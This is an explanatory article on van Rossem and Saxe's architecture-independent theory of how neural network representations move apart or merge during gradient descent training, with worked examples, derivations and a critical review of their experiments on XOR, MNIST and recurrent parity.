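# Van Rossem and Saxe's theory of universal representation learning dynamics

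## The question the paper asks and the ideas it builds on

The theory of universal representation learning dynamics is a mathematical model of how an artificial neural network's internal representations change during training. Loek van Rossem and Andrew Saxe of University College London proposed it in *When Representations Align* (2024). A neural network is a function built from layers of simple units, joined by connections with adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and an input's representation is the vector of activations it produces in a chosen hidden layer. The theory describes how the distance between two inputs' representations changes during training, without specifying the network's architecture (the number, size, type and wiring of its layers).

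Networks with quite different designs often learn similar representations. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reviews reports of this similarity across random starting weights, widths, architectures and training objectives, and even between vision and language models. Such networks can also behave similarly. Image generators built on transformers and on U-Nets, a convolutional design, produce nearly the same picture from the same random noise. Vision transformers match human neural responses to natural images about as well as trained convolutional networks do, according to the abstract of *When representations align*, the earlier workshop version of van Rossem and Saxe's paper.

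An exact theory of learning usually applies to only one simple kind of network, and van Rossem and Saxe point out that any small change to the architecture requires substantially reworking the analysis. State-of-the-art models are too complex to solve this way. But if different networks still learn in similar ways, a description that leaves out the architecture might capture what they share.

Van Rossem and Saxe treat a large network as a pair of arbitrary smooth functions, one from input to representation and one from representation to output. From this they derive equations for two inputs with nearby representations. The solutions match small trained networks of many designs fairly well, with only two constants fitted for each network. Van Rossem and Saxe take this as a sign that gradient descent, the training procedure these networks share, may already contain some of the essentials of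 representation learning, so these need not come from architecture alone. Although they use the word "universal", they do not claim that the model describes all networks accurately, and they see no clear way to extend it to larger datasets.

The work first appeared at UniReps, a NeurIPS 2023 workshop on unifying representations in neural models. Van Rossem and Saxe posted the full paper in February 2024 and published it that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Vienna. For the conference version, they changed the abstract's statement that the choice of architecture "affects" the learned representations to the statement that it "is commonly understood to affect" them.

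### A network small enough to follow by hand

A deep network can be split at any hidden layer into two parts. The encoder map is the part from the input to that layer, and the decoder map is the part from that layer to the output. For example, a network might have one input number x, two hidden units and one output number, with every unit just summing its weighted inputs. The hidden units have activations a₁x and a₂x, so the representation of x is the vector (a₁x, a₂x), and the output is b₁a₁x + b₂a₂x. The encoder map here consists of the weights a₁ and a₂, and the decoder map consists of b₁ and b₂.

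Suppose the task is to return the input unchanged, and the training inputs are 1 and 2. Encoder weights of 0.6 and 0.8, with decoder weights of 0.6 and 0.8, solve it exactly. The two representations are then (0.6, 0.8) and (1.2, 1.6), and the representational distance ||dh|| between them is 1. Multiplying the encoder weights by ten and dividing the decoder weights by ten leaves every output the same but increases the representational distance to 10. Correct outputs therefore do not determine the representation, which depends on where training starts and how it proceeds.

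Gradient descent works on a loss, here half the average squared difference between the outputs and their targets. At each step one computes how the loss would change with each weight θ, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

Δθ = −η ∂L/∂θ,

where η is the learning rate. When the steps are small enough, their sequence comes close to a smooth path, and a differential equation can replace the update rule:

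dθ/dt = −(1/τ) ∂L/∂θ, with τ = 1/η.

In the small network, a₁ changes at a rate proportional to b₁ times the remaining error, and b₁ changes at a rate proportional to a₁ times the same error. How fast each layer learns therefore depends on the size of the other layer's weights, so training can be complicated even when the network's output is a linear function of its input.

Nobody can solve these equations one by one for a network with millions of weights. An effective theory instead describes the system with a few measurable quantities and absorbs the remaining detail into fitted constants, much as Galileo could describe a falling stone with one measured acceleration and no theory of gravity. Van Rossem and Saxe keep three quantities: the representational distance, the distance between the two predicted outputs, and a measure of how well the predicted difference lines up with the target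 difference. Depth, width and type of unit enter only through two effective learning rates, 1/τ_h for the encoder map and 1/τ_y for the decoder map.

### Rich and lazy training

The small network trains in two very different ways depending on the size of its initial weights. If the encoder weights start at 10 and 10 and the decoder weights at 10 and −10, the two hidden units cancel and the output begins at zero. Gradient descent then has to change each weight by only about 0.025 to get the outputs right, and the representational distance between the inputs 1 and 2 stays at 14.14. If all the weights start a hundred times smaller, the output again begins at zero, but the weights have to change much more. The first encoder weight grows tenfold, to about 1, while the second shrinks to about 0.01, and the representational distance rises from 0.14 to 1.

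Large starting weights put the network in the lazy regime, where representations stay close to their random starting structure, while small ones put it in the rich regime, where the data reshape the representations. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) named lazy training in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* and defined it as training throughout which the whole model behaves like its linear approximation around the starting weights. They showed that the effect comes from scale and is not limited to very large networks. If the output of almost any model is multiplied by a large factor and starts near zero, a tiny change in the weights is enough to fit the data, and the linear approximation stays accurate over that short distance. Larger starting weights have the same effect in many standard networks.

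Lazy training can reach near-zero training error, which makes it attractive to theorists, but it looks like a poor explanation of why networks work. In Chizat and colleagues' tests, a two-layer network generalised worse the larger its starting weights were, and common convolutional networks for images performed worse when they trained lazily.

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, fully worked out how a family of simple linear networks moves between the regimes as the scale of the starting weights changes. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues, including Saxe, found in *Get rich quick* (2024) that the relative scale of the layers matters as well. In linear networks, rapid rich learning requires layers that start in balance and learn at similar speeds. In nonlinear networks, starting weights that make the earlier layers learn faster can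 speed up rich learning, while weights that make the later layers learn faster can leave the network lazy even when the overall scale is small. Using "small initial weights" as shorthand for the rich regime is therefore fairly safe only when no layer starts far out of proportion to the others.

Van Rossem and Saxe use smoothness to explain why the scale of the initial weights matters. Large initial weights put the representations of different inputs far apart, so a flexible decoder map can fit each output separately without any change to the encoder map. Small initial weights put the representations close together, where a smooth decoder map cannot easily treat them differently. In this case, known as the rich regime, the targets influence how the representations move. If two nearby inputs have different targets, their representations must move apart before both outputs can be correct. If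 the targets agree and one input already has the correct output, the encoder map can correct the other by moving its representation towards the first.

### Two senses of universality

The paper's equations describe the course of training, so they concern universality of dynamics, the claim that different architectures follow the same equations during training. Its title may also bring to mind universality of representations, a separate claim that different trained networks end with similar representations, features or circuits (groups of units that together carry out some step of a computation).

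The small network's two training runs obeyed the same equations and differed only in their starting weights, but one ended with a representational distance of 14 and the other with a distance of 1. The rich regime doesn't guarantee agreement in van Rossem and Saxe's model either, because the final distance there still depends on the ratio of the two effective learning rates, which can differ between networks.

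Networks can also end training with matching representations without a shared training history. *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025) proves that two deep linear networks of different sizes, trained on different but related data, can learn perfectly aligned representations. The paper's explanation is that training is irreversible and helps erase traces of the starting weights. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, breaks the alignment.

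Researchers dispute whether large trained models converge on common representations, partly because they use similarity measures that differ in strictness. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that stretching all the distances between representations unevenly, while keeping their order, leaves every input's nearest neighbours unchanged but can lower centered kernel alignment, a widely used global score. Two networks that differ in this way would count as alike by their nearest neighbours but less alike by centered kernel alignment.

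### The theories it starts from

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the training of deep linear networks, in which every unit only sums its weighted inputs, as in the small example. Extra layers add nothing to what such a network can compute, but they do change how it trains. The solution requires specially aligned starting weights, and inputs whose components are uncorrelated and equally strong. Training then splits into independent parts, one for each pattern of correlation between inputs and targets. Let s be the strength of one such correlation, and let u be the product of the encoder and decoder weights that carry it. If those two weights start out equal, then

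τ du/dt = 2u(s − u).

Progress is slow while u is small and again as it nears s, so the curve is S-shaped. With s = 1 and u starting at one millionth, u takes about 5.8τ to reach a tenth of its final value and another 2.2τ to reach nine tenths. A correlation twice as strong takes roughly half as long. Even a model that one can solve on paper therefore shows the long plateaus and sudden improvements familiar from much larger networks. Saxe and colleagues saw similar curves in a nonlinear network on the same task, but cautioned that the resemblance probably depends on the problem. No exact mathematical result connects the linear and nonlinear cases, and van Rossem and Saxe wanted to make the relationship more explicit.

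The neural tangent kernel is an earlier theory that applies across many architectures. For two inputs, it multiplies each weight's influence on one output by its influence on the other, then sums these products over all the weights. The result measures how far a training step on one input shifts the output for the other. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) proved that, for fully connected networks, this kernel stays constant during training in the limit of infinitely wide hidden layers. With a squared-error loss, training then reduces to a linear equation with a known solution. But as the layers widen, the change in each hidden unit's activation shrinks towards zero, and the output changes only because many tiny changes add up. Because representations hardly change in this limit, known as the lazy regime, it cannot explain how the data shape them.

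Infinite width alone does not freeze a network's representations. Simon and colleagues explain that the representations of infinitely wide networks do change when the final layer's weights are scaled down by the width instead of by its square root. Van Rossem and Saxe wanted a theory of the regime in which the data shape the representation, and they wanted it to be as general as the kernel theory.

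Van Rossem and Saxe justify ignoring architecture with the universal approximation theorems, according to which a large enough nonlinear network can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. These theorems guarantee that suitable weights exist, but they don't describe how gradient descent moves through the possible functions, and an architecture could still steer that movement. Van Rossem and Saxe therefore also assume that a large and flexible network changes like an arbitrary smooth function during training. They call this the expressivity assumption and present it as a modelling choice, without deriving it.

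Van Rossem and Saxe also need to justify studying two inputs in isolation, since real datasets hold thousands. They point to local elasticity, which He and Su (2019) described in *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks*. He and Su took a training step on one input, then measured how much the prediction for a second input changed relative to the prediction for the first. In nonlinear networks, this relative change shrinks as the inputs become less similar, so a step on a picture of a German shepherd should barely change the prediction for a trailer truck. On two synthetic datasets, the correlation between distance and relative change was −0.97 and −0.92 for nonlinear networks, against −0.48 and −0.14 for linear networks of the same size. If distant inputs barely affect each other, the behaviour of a close pair may reveal something about the whole dataset.

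That is suggestive, but it falls short of what the theory needs. He and Su measured predictions, not hidden representations, and the similarity scores they based on the effect worked better with trained weights than with random ones. Van Rossem and Saxe's equations start from random weights. In the rich regime these weights are small, so all the representations start close together, and each input in a large dataset has many close neighbours when training begins.

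## The equations for two data points

### From a network to three numbers

Van Rossem and Saxe start from a dataset of two inputs, x₁ and x₂, with targets y₁ and y₂. The network f trains on half the average squared error:

L = ¼ ( ||f(x₁) − y₁||² + ||f(x₂) − y₂||² ).

Van Rossem and Saxe found no way to write the ideal equations, in which gradient descent would act on the encoder and decoder maps as whole functions and the weights would not appear. The update to the encoder map depends on the slope of the decoder map, and how that slope changes depends on how the weights produce it. But if the two representations are close together, the slopes provide nearly all the information needed, because a smooth function is almost a straight line over a short distance.

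They therefore replace both maps with linear approximations around the midpoint of the pair. The matrix D_h gives the change in representation for a small change in input, and the matrix D_y gives the change in output for a small change in representation. The difference between the two representations is then

dh = D_h(x₂ − x₁),

and the difference between the two predicted outputs is

dy = D_y dh.

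With ȳ for the output at the midpoint, the predictions are ȳ − ½dy for x₁ and ȳ + ½dy for x₂. Putting these into the loss splits it into two parts:

L = ½ ||ȳ − ½(y₁ + y₂)||² + ⅛ ||dy − (y₂ − y₁)||².

The part with ȳ measures the error in the average output, and the part with dy measures the error in the difference between the outputs. The average has no effect on the representational distance. Under gradient descent, ȳ approaches the average target exponentially, with its own time constant.

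The main modelling assumption comes next. Van Rossem and Saxe apply gradient descent directly to the two matrices, as if their entries were the network's weights:

dD_h/dt = −(1/τ_h) ∂L/∂D_h and dD_y/dt = −(1/τ_y) ∂L/∂D_y.

In a real network, gradient descent changes the weights, and each weight usually affects many entries of these matrices, so the entries cannot move independently or all at the same speed. The expressivity assumption lets van Rossem and Saxe ignore these dependencies and keep a single constant rate for each map, although they note that the real slopes need not move this way. In a follow-up on recurrent networks, *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025), they defend the equations only as a description of a simple behaviour that any expressive network could in principle show.

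One more restriction is necessary. In general, the change in dy depends on the whole matrix D_y, so no short list of lengths and angles would be enough to predict it. Van Rossem and Saxe consider only solutions in which the two representations move straight towards or away from each other, so that dh changes length but not direction. Three numbers are then enough: the squared representational distance ||dh||², the squared distance between the predictions ||dy||², and an alignment

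w = ||dy||² − dy · (y₂ − y₁).

They obey three equations that refer to nothing else that changes:

d||dh||²/dt = −(1/τ_h) ||x₂ − x₁||² w

d||dy||²/dt = −w [ (1/τ_y) ||dh||² + (1/τ_h) ||x₂ − x₁||² ||dy||²/||dh||² ]

dw/dt = −(1/2τ_y) (3w − ||dy||² + ||y₂ − y₁||²) ||dh||² − (1/2τ_h) ||x₂ − x₁||² (||dy||² + w) w/||dh||².

(Differentiating the loss exactly gives half these rates, as in the 2025 paper. The fitted constants absorb the factor of two.)

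The sign of w determines whether the representations move together or apart. Suppose the outputs are single numbers and the targets differ by 1. If the predictions differ by 0.4, w is 0.16 − 0.4 = −0.24, and the representations move apart. If the predictions differ by 1.5, w is 0.75, and the representations move together.

If D_h and D_y are treated as layers of weights, these dynamics are exactly those of a two-layer linear network with a bias and a separate learning rate for each layer. Van Rossem and Saxe point this out but deny that they are modelling the network as linear. D_h and D_y are slopes near one pair of points. Another pair would have different slopes, and the network as a whole can compute a highly nonlinear function. The approximation holds only while the representations stay close, so it should fail when very large initial weights put them far apart.

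### Where the two representations end up

The final distance follows from a quantity that stays constant throughout training. Define the encoder map's squared gain as ||dh||²/||x₂ − x₁||², the factor by which it stretches the squared distance between the inputs. The decoder map's squared gain is ||dy||²/||dh||². According to the equations above, the encoder's squared gain changes at the rate −w/τ_h and the decoder's at the rate −w/τ_y. The two always rise or fall together, in a fixed proportion, so the combination

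||dy||²/||dh||² − (τ_h/τ_y) ||dh||²/||x₂ − x₁||²

never changes. Kunin and colleagues found the same kind of conserved quantity in a linear network with one hidden unit and a separate learning rate for each layer.

When training has succeeded, the predicted difference equals the target difference, so one can replace ||dy||² with ||y₂ − y₁||² and set the combination equal to its starting value. The result is a quadratic equation for the final squared distance:

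(||dh||²)² − A_high ||dh||² − A_low² = 0,

where

A_high = ||dh(0)||² − (τ_y/τ_h) ||x₂ − x₁||² ||dy(0)||²/||dh(0)||²

A_low = √(τ_y/τ_h) · ||x₂ − x₁|| · ||y₂ − y₁||.

A squared distance cannot be negative, which leaves one solution:

||dh(∞)||² = ½A_high + √(¼A_high² + A_low²).

Van Rossem and Saxe also checked that this end point is stable. The distance can also come to rest at zero, but when the targets differ, a small push in the right direction makes it grow again.

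A_high depends on the initial weights and the inputs, while A_low depends on the inputs and targets. If the initial weights are tiny, A_high is close to zero and the final squared distance is A_low. The final distance still depends on the ratio τ_y/τ_h. If one network's ratio is sixteen times another's, its final representational distance between the same two points is twice as large.

The table gives the predicted result for several starting points when the effective learning rates are equal, the inputs are 0.5 apart and the targets are 1 apart. With these values, A_low is 0.5.

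| Encoder squared gain at start | Decoder squared gain at start | A_high | Starting squared distance | Final squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nearly 0 | nearly 0 | nearly 0 | nearly 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 4 | −0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 400 | 100 | 75 | 100 | 75 |
| 100 | 400 | −75 | 25 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 25 | 0.5 |

To stretch an input distance of 0.5 into an output distance of 1, the squared gains of the network's two maps must multiply to 4. A network that starts from tiny weights ends up with a squared gain of 2 in each map. If the squared gains start at 4 and 1, their product is already right, so neither needs to change as long as the predicted difference also has the right sign. Moving the larger gain from the first map to the second leaves the size of the output difference unchanged but divides the squared representational distance by four.

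Van Rossem and Saxe write that the final squared distance converges to A_high when both starting gains are large, but the bottom half of the table shows that the prediction tends to A_high only if A_high is positive and much larger than A_low. The claim holds for gains of 400 and 100. With the gains swapped, A_high is −75, which is impossible for a squared distance, and the representations end up almost at the same point. With gains of 100 and 100, the result is the same as from tiny weights. The balance between the maps therefore matters as well as their overall scale. In an illustration in their appendix, van Rossem and Saxe draw both squared gains at random from the same bell curve and assume equal learning rates. A_high is then centred on zero, so half of these networks would have a negative A_high.

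Exact results for linear networks agree. In *From Lazy to Rich*, Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024) solved two-layer linear networks with a fixed imbalance between the layers. Perfectly balanced layers produced representations that matched the task at any overall scale. When the layers are imbalanced, the one with larger weights learns little about the task and the one with smaller weights takes on the task's structure. In the start with gains of 100 and 400, for example, the decoder's squared gain falls only from 400 to 300, so the encoder must shrink the distance between the representations until a decoder that steep gives the right output difference. The final distance is tiny but proportional to the distance between the targets.

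Balance also depends on direction. In the lazy run of the previous section's two-unit network, every weight starts at 10 or −10, but the decoder's weights cancel along dh, so its gain there is zero. A_high is 200, and the formula gives a final distance of 14.14, which matches the exact calculation. When the starting weights are a hundred times smaller, the formula gives 1.005 and the exact answer is 1.000. This second result is fairly reassuring about the no-rotation restriction, because dh turned by about 45 degrees during training, violating the restriction, and the formula's final distance was still nearly exact.

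A conserved quantity keeps some information about the starting weights until the end of training. It stays constant only under gradient descent in very small steps, without noise or weight decay. *Neural Thermodynamics* describes how irreversible training erases this information. Shi and colleagues prove that for a linear autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, the training procedure determines whether separate runs end with the same distances. The formula's dependence on the starting gains is therefore probably less reliable than its prediction for tiny weights, where the starting gains hardly matter.

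### When points with equal targets merge

If the two targets are the same, A_low is zero, so the final squared distance is A_high when A_high is positive and zero otherwise. The points therefore merge exactly when A_high is zero or negative, that is, when τ_y times the decoder's starting squared gain is at least τ_h times the encoder's.

Suppose both targets are 1 and the network predicts 1 for the first input and 0.6 for the second. The decoder map can close the gap by becoming flatter between the two representations. The encoder map can close it by moving the representations together, since a continuous decoder gives nearby points nearby outputs. Gradient descent does both at once. The decoder's contribution is large when the representations are far apart, because a small change in slope then changes the outputs a lot, while the encoder's is large when the decoder is steep.

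The outputs agree as soon as either the decoder's slope or the distance between the representations reaches zero. The representations merge if the distance reaches zero first. If the decoder becomes flat first, the error disappears and the representations stay apart. The sign of A_high depends on which contribution is larger at the start. With squared gains of 4 for the encoder and 1 for the decoder, and inputs 0.5 apart as before, the squared distance between the representations falls from 1.0 to 0.75 and stops. With the gains swapped, it falls from 0.25 towards zero.

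The whole course of this movement has an exact solution. When the targets are equal, w equals ||dy||², and the conserved quantity reduces the three equations to one:

d||dh||²/dt = −(1/τ_y) ||dh||² (||dh||² − A_high).

If A_high is negative, the distance eventually shrinks exponentially. In the swapped example, the squared distance is below 0.005 after a time of 5τ_y. If A_high is zero, the points still merge, but much more slowly. The squared distance then falls roughly in inverse proportion to the training time.

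When the initial weights are small, the sign of A_high matters less. A_high cannot exceed the starting squared distance, so points with equal targets never end further apart than they began. If both squared gains start at one millionth, the example's two inputs begin with a squared distance of 0.00000025. They finish at 0.5 if their targets are 1 apart, and at or below the starting value if their targets are equal. Any pair with equal targets has therefore merged on the scale of the trained representation.

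Van Rossem and Saxe think this may help explain why networks with far more weights than they need sometimes learn a structured representation even without a penalty on complexity. Gradient descent follows the direction that lowers the loss fastest. When many representations start close together, grouping the inputs by their targets may lower the loss faster than learning each answer separately.

### The plateau at small weights

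The same equations predict that training from small weights begins with a long period in which almost nothing happens. Each map learns at a speed proportional to the gain of the other, so when both gains are tiny, both maps are nearly stuck. For equal learning rates and gains that start out equal, with the predicted difference pointing the right way, the equations reduce to

τ d||dh||²/dt = ||dh||² (A_low − ||dh||²).

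This curve has the same S-shape as the learning curve of a deep linear network. In the example with squared gains of one millionth, the squared distance takes about 25τ to reach a tenth of its final value and only another 9τ to reach nine tenths. Making the starting squared gains ten times smaller delays the rise by about 4.6τ.

The loss also has a plateau. The error in the average output can disappear early, because ȳ does not depend on either gain. The rest of the loss, ⅛||dy − (y₂ − y₁)||², then stays near 0.125 in the example until the representations separate. The network quickly learns to give both inputs the average answer and only later learns to tell them apart. Fitting the loss curve requires one more constant, the time constant of ȳ.

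When the initial weights are large, the predictions usually start much further apart than the targets, so the pair at first behaves as if its targets were equal. Both gains are already large, so the loss starts falling immediately, without a plateau.

Other theories explain such plateaus by saddle points, where the loss is flat but still falls in some directions. A network with all its weights set to zero is usually at a saddle point, so small initial weights start it close to one. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) studies how deep networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, escape from this first saddle. Training can then pass close to further saddles, with a plateau at each and a sharp drop in the loss between them. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and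 Latham, 2025) uses this sequence to explain why a general class of networks learns simple solutions before complex ones. When *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) reviewed proofs of this sequence, they covered only linear networks and two-layer nonlinear networks on particular data. Two data points give a network only one difference to learn, so van Rossem and Saxe's equations describe the escape from the saddle at zero but not the later steps.

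### What the equations leave out

The equations use the plain distance between the inputs, so they do not account for architectural bias, a network's built-in tendency to treat some inputs alike. For example, a convolutional network can respond almost identically to a picture and a slightly shifted copy of it, even if the two are far apart pixel by pixel. A fitted learning rate could correct for this in one pair, but the same rate would then be wrong for pairs that the network does not treat alike. Van Rossem and Saxe expect such biases to interact with the effect they describe.

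The equations also don't account for other data points. In a real dataset, every point affects the same encoder and decoder maps, and predictions made separately for each pair may be inconsistent. Suppose three inputs lie at 0, 1 and 1.04 on a line, with targets 0, 0 and 1. For tiny weights and equal learning rates, the formula gives the first two inputs the same representation but places the third at a distance of 1.02 from the first and 0.2 from the second, which is impossible.

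The theory treats the effective learning rates as constants, but in a deep network they change during training. For example, if the encoder map is a chain of ten linear units with one weight each, all equal to a, its effective learning rate is exactly 10a¹⁸ times the ordinary learning rate. As the weights grow from 0.9 to 1.0, the effective rate rises almost sevenfold. If the decoder's rate rises in the same proportion, the ratio τ_y/τ_h stays fixed, so the predicted final distance is unaffected and only the timing is wrong. If the two rates rise by different factors, the conserved quantity is no longer constant, and the formula for the final distance is no longer exactly justified.

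## How well trained networks follow the equations

### Two points in eleven networks

The simplest test of the equations uses a network that learns only two examples. Van Rossem and Saxe trained it on the inputs −1 and −0.5, with targets 0.6 and 1.6, using plain gradient descent for 6,000 passes through the pair. Their default network has 20 fully connected hidden layers, each with 500 leaky ReLU units, which leave positive inputs unchanged and shrink negative ones. They took the representation from the layer halfway through the network.

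Ten other networks each differ from this default. One has convolutional layers, one has skip connections that carry activations past the next two layers, and one uses dropout, which switches off a random tenth of the units at each training step. Three more are a shallow network with two hidden layers, a narrow one with 50 units per layer and a linear one. The remaining four replace the leaky ReLU with another nonlinearity (ReLU, ELU, tanh or swish). None of the eleven networks uses attention, which transformers use to combine information from different parts of their input.

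For each network, van Rossem and Saxe fitted two effective learning rates by minimising the squared difference between the theoretical and measured curves for ||dh||², ||dy||² and w. The fitted solutions follow the measurements fairly closely in all eleven networks, whose curves have the same form but change at different speeds.

The starting weights differ too, because van Rossem and Saxe scaled them separately for each network to get rich learning. The multiplier on a standard random initialisation ranges from 0.1 for the network with skip connections to 1.7 for the swish network. The experiment therefore shows that each of these architectures follows the equations at some well-chosen starting scale, but not that they would all do so with the usual settings.

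The task is also easy. A straight line passes through any two points, so even a linear network can solve it, and the equations are themselves those of a two-layer linear network. Of the three curves, the one for w also adds no information once dy is known. The outputs are single numbers and the targets differ by 1, so w always equals ||dy||² − dy.

Two free constants might be enough to fit almost any simple curve, so van Rossem and Saxe also fitted four altered versions of the equations to the default network. The original equations had a fit error of 0.92. The error rose to 15.35 when they doubled one of the rates, 16.61 when they squared w in the equation for the representational distance, 2.99 when they flipped a sign, and 5.64 when they deleted a term.

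This control shows that not just any equations would fit, but the altered versions are weak alternatives. With w squared, the representations can only move together, whereas this pair has to move apart. The other three alterations break the fixed relationship between ||dy||² and w, so no network with a single output could follow them exactly. A comparison with another plausible two-constant model would have been more informative.

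### Large starting weights and early layers

The theory predicts a plateau when the initial weights are small and an immediate change when they are large. The default network behaved this way when van Rossem and Saxe raised the multiplier on its initial weights from 0.9 to 1.1 and then 1.3, and its loss curves also matched the theory.

At a multiplier of 1.4, the equations no longer matched the network. The multiplier applies at every layer, so by the tenth layer the same random draw puts the two representations about 80 times further apart at 1.4 than at 0.9. The linear approximation fails at that distance, as van Rossem and Saxe expected.

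The equations also fail in roughly the first half of the default network's layers. Van Rossem and Saxe attribute this to the same approximation, because representations in early layers start too far apart for it to hold. If each layer multiplies the squared distance between two points by 0.8 at the start of training, the squared distance is about half its original value after three layers and about 4% after fifteen. The encoder map before an early layer is also shallow, so a lack of expressivity may contribute.

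In the later layers, the fitted constants change with depth as expected. Gradient descent changes a map faster when the map contains more weights. As the chosen layer moves towards the output, the encoder map gains weights and the decoder map loses them, and the encoder's effective learning rate rises while the decoder's falls. According to the formula for tiny weights, the same two points should then end up further apart in later layers.

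### Predictions for new pairs

Van Rossem and Saxe tested whether the theory could predict runs it had not been fitted to, which is stronger evidence than a fit to a finished run. They fitted the effective learning rates of each architecture at one setting, with inputs 0.5 apart and targets 1 apart, and averaged them over 50 runs. They then used these averages, without refitting, to predict the final representational distance in 25 further runs, with input distances between 0.5 and 1.5 and target distances between 0 and 1. They discarded runs that did not converge.

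For small weights, the formula predicts that the final squared distance is proportional to the input distance times the target distance. The final distances broadly followed the predictions across the architectures. This is probably the paper's best evidence for the formula, since van Rossem and Saxe fitted no parameters to the new pairs. However, each network was trained on only two examples.

### Four points: the XOR task

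XOR is a small task that no linear network can solve. The inputs are (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), and the target is 1 if exactly one of the two numbers is 1, and 0 otherwise. With small initial weights, the theory predicts that (0,0) will merge with (1,1) and that (1,0) will merge with (0,1). With large initial weights, neither pair should merge.

The 20-layer network did both. Van Rossem and Saxe reused the effective learning rates from the two-point test, and the predicted distances matched the learned ones at small, intermediate and large initial weights. XOR happens to suit a theory of pairs because every two inputs with different targets are exactly 1 apart, as are their targets, which makes the separate predictions for the six pairs consistent.

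A network with one hidden layer of 500 units merged only one of the two pairs at small weights. Van Rossem and Saxe take this as a sign of how much the theory relies on high expressivity. This network could not have merged both pairs and still solved the task. Its encoder multiplies the input by a matrix W, adds a constant and applies a leaky ReLU, which gives different numbers different outputs. Merging (0,0) with (1,1) therefore requires W(1,1) = 0, and merging (1,0) with (0,1) requires W(1,−1) = 0. Both hold only if W is zero, which would merge all four points and make the task impossible.

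Adding units would not help, because the argument holds for any width. A network with one wide hidden layer can, as a whole, approximate any continuous function, but the theory requires the encoder map to be flexible on its own. A "large enough" network must therefore also have enough layers before the one being measured.

### Blobs and handwritten digits

The next task has 1,800 examples. Each input is a 5-by-5-pixel image of a blurred spot, with a signal for one of two contexts. The network must report the spot's horizontal position in one context and its vertical position in the other. Flesch and colleagues found in 2022 that a two-layer ReLU network discards the irrelevant position when its initial weights are small and keeps both positions when the weights are large. Van Rossem and Saxe found the same in a five-layer tanh network. With small initial weights, the representations in each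 context collapsed onto a line.

The formula predicts one line, because every spot in one context has spots in the other with the same target, but the experiment gave two. Van Rossem and Saxe point out that inputs from different contexts are much further apart, so the starting weights must be smaller for the remaining distance between their representations to disappear. When they reduced the multiplier from 0.5 to 0.275, the two lines merged. The formula was right in the limit, but a network can be well inside the rich regime without being close to that limit.

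The largest test used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Van Rossem and Saxe trained a network with four hidden layers on the full training set and followed two randomly chosen images, a zero and a one. After they fitted the two constants, the curves still resembled the theory qualitatively. Results were slightly worse for pairs of digits that look more alike, such as a three and an eight. They also compared the linear part of each map with the next correction for 1,000 random pairs. The linear part dominated for nearby representations but became less accurate with distance.

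They then compared the final distances among the first 100 digits, averaged over 50 training runs, with the formula. To reduce the contradictions between predictions made pair by pair, they replaced each predicted squared distance D_ij with a weighted sum over all pairs:

D′_ij = Σ_kl exp(−D_ik) exp(−D_lj) D_kl.

A pair (k, l) has a large weight in this sum if k lies near i and l lies near j. Van Rossem and Saxe call the choice "somewhat arbitrary" and do not guarantee that it works. Because the weights do not add up to one, the corrected values predict the pattern of large and small distances but not their actual size.

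The correlation between the corrected predictions and the measured distances was 0.703. Excluding pairs of the same digit lowered it to 0.512, so the prediction accounts for about a quarter of the variation among pairs of different digits. If each digit has its own output unit, as is usual, all those pairs have the same target distance, and the formula can distinguish them only by how different the images are. Van Rossem and Saxe do not report how well pixel distances alone predict the measured distances, so it is hard to tell how much the theory adds. The result gives the theory some support, but the theory does not yet describe a network trained on a real dataset in any detail.

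### Training with Adam

All these networks learned by gradient descent, from which van Rossem and Saxe derived the equations. Many practitioners instead use Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. When van Rossem and Saxe trained the default network on two points with Adam, the equations fitted poorly, especially early in training.

The final structure was largely the same with Adam as the optimiser. The 20-layer network still merged both XOR pairs at small weights, the network with one hidden layer still failed to, and the blob and MNIST results still resembled the predictions. The tendency of points with equal targets to merge therefore seems more general than the equations for how they merge. Changing the optimiser alone changes the curves, though, so the universality of the dynamics is limited even within one architecture.

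### From merging points to an algorithm

In their 2025 study of recurrent networks, van Rossem and Saxe applied the same idea to generalisation. A recurrent network reads a sequence and updates its hidden activations after each symbol. In the streaming parity task, it reads zeros and ones and has to output 1 if it has seen an odd number of ones so far, and 0 otherwise. After the researchers trained a network with 100 ReLU units on all sequences of up to ten symbols, it also solved sequences of up to 10,000 symbols.

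A finite automaton can solve this task with two states, one for "even" and one for "odd", by switching state whenever it reads a 1. To look for such an automaton inside the network, van Rossem and Saxe treated the representation after each sequence as a state and counted two states as the same when they were nearly identical. Early in training, the states spread out into a tree with a separate branch for each sequence. Around the time the training loss reached zero, states began to merge, and eventually only a finite set remained. Each new symbol then leads to a state that the network already handles correctly, so the length of the sequence no longer matters.

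The 2024 equations needed some adaptation, because one cannot vary symbols smoothly as one can vary numbers. Van Rossem and Saxe let the two representations move freely and gave the network a separate decoder map for each of the N ways in which the training sequences continue. Two states merge if their targets agree after every shared continuation and

C < N·G^(n−m).

Here m is the length of the shorter of the two sequences, n is the length of the shortest continuation, and G is the factor, less than 1, by which the untrained network shrinks distances at each step. C is an unknown constant that depends on the architecture. A larger N makes merging easier because each decoder map learns from a small share of the loss, while the representations learn from all of it.

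The condition implies that only sufficiently long sequences merge. If G is 0.1, adding one symbol to both sequences multiplies G^(n−m) by ten. It also roughly halves N, because fewer continuations fit within ten symbols, but the net effect favours merging. In the experiment, sequences did merge only above a certain length.

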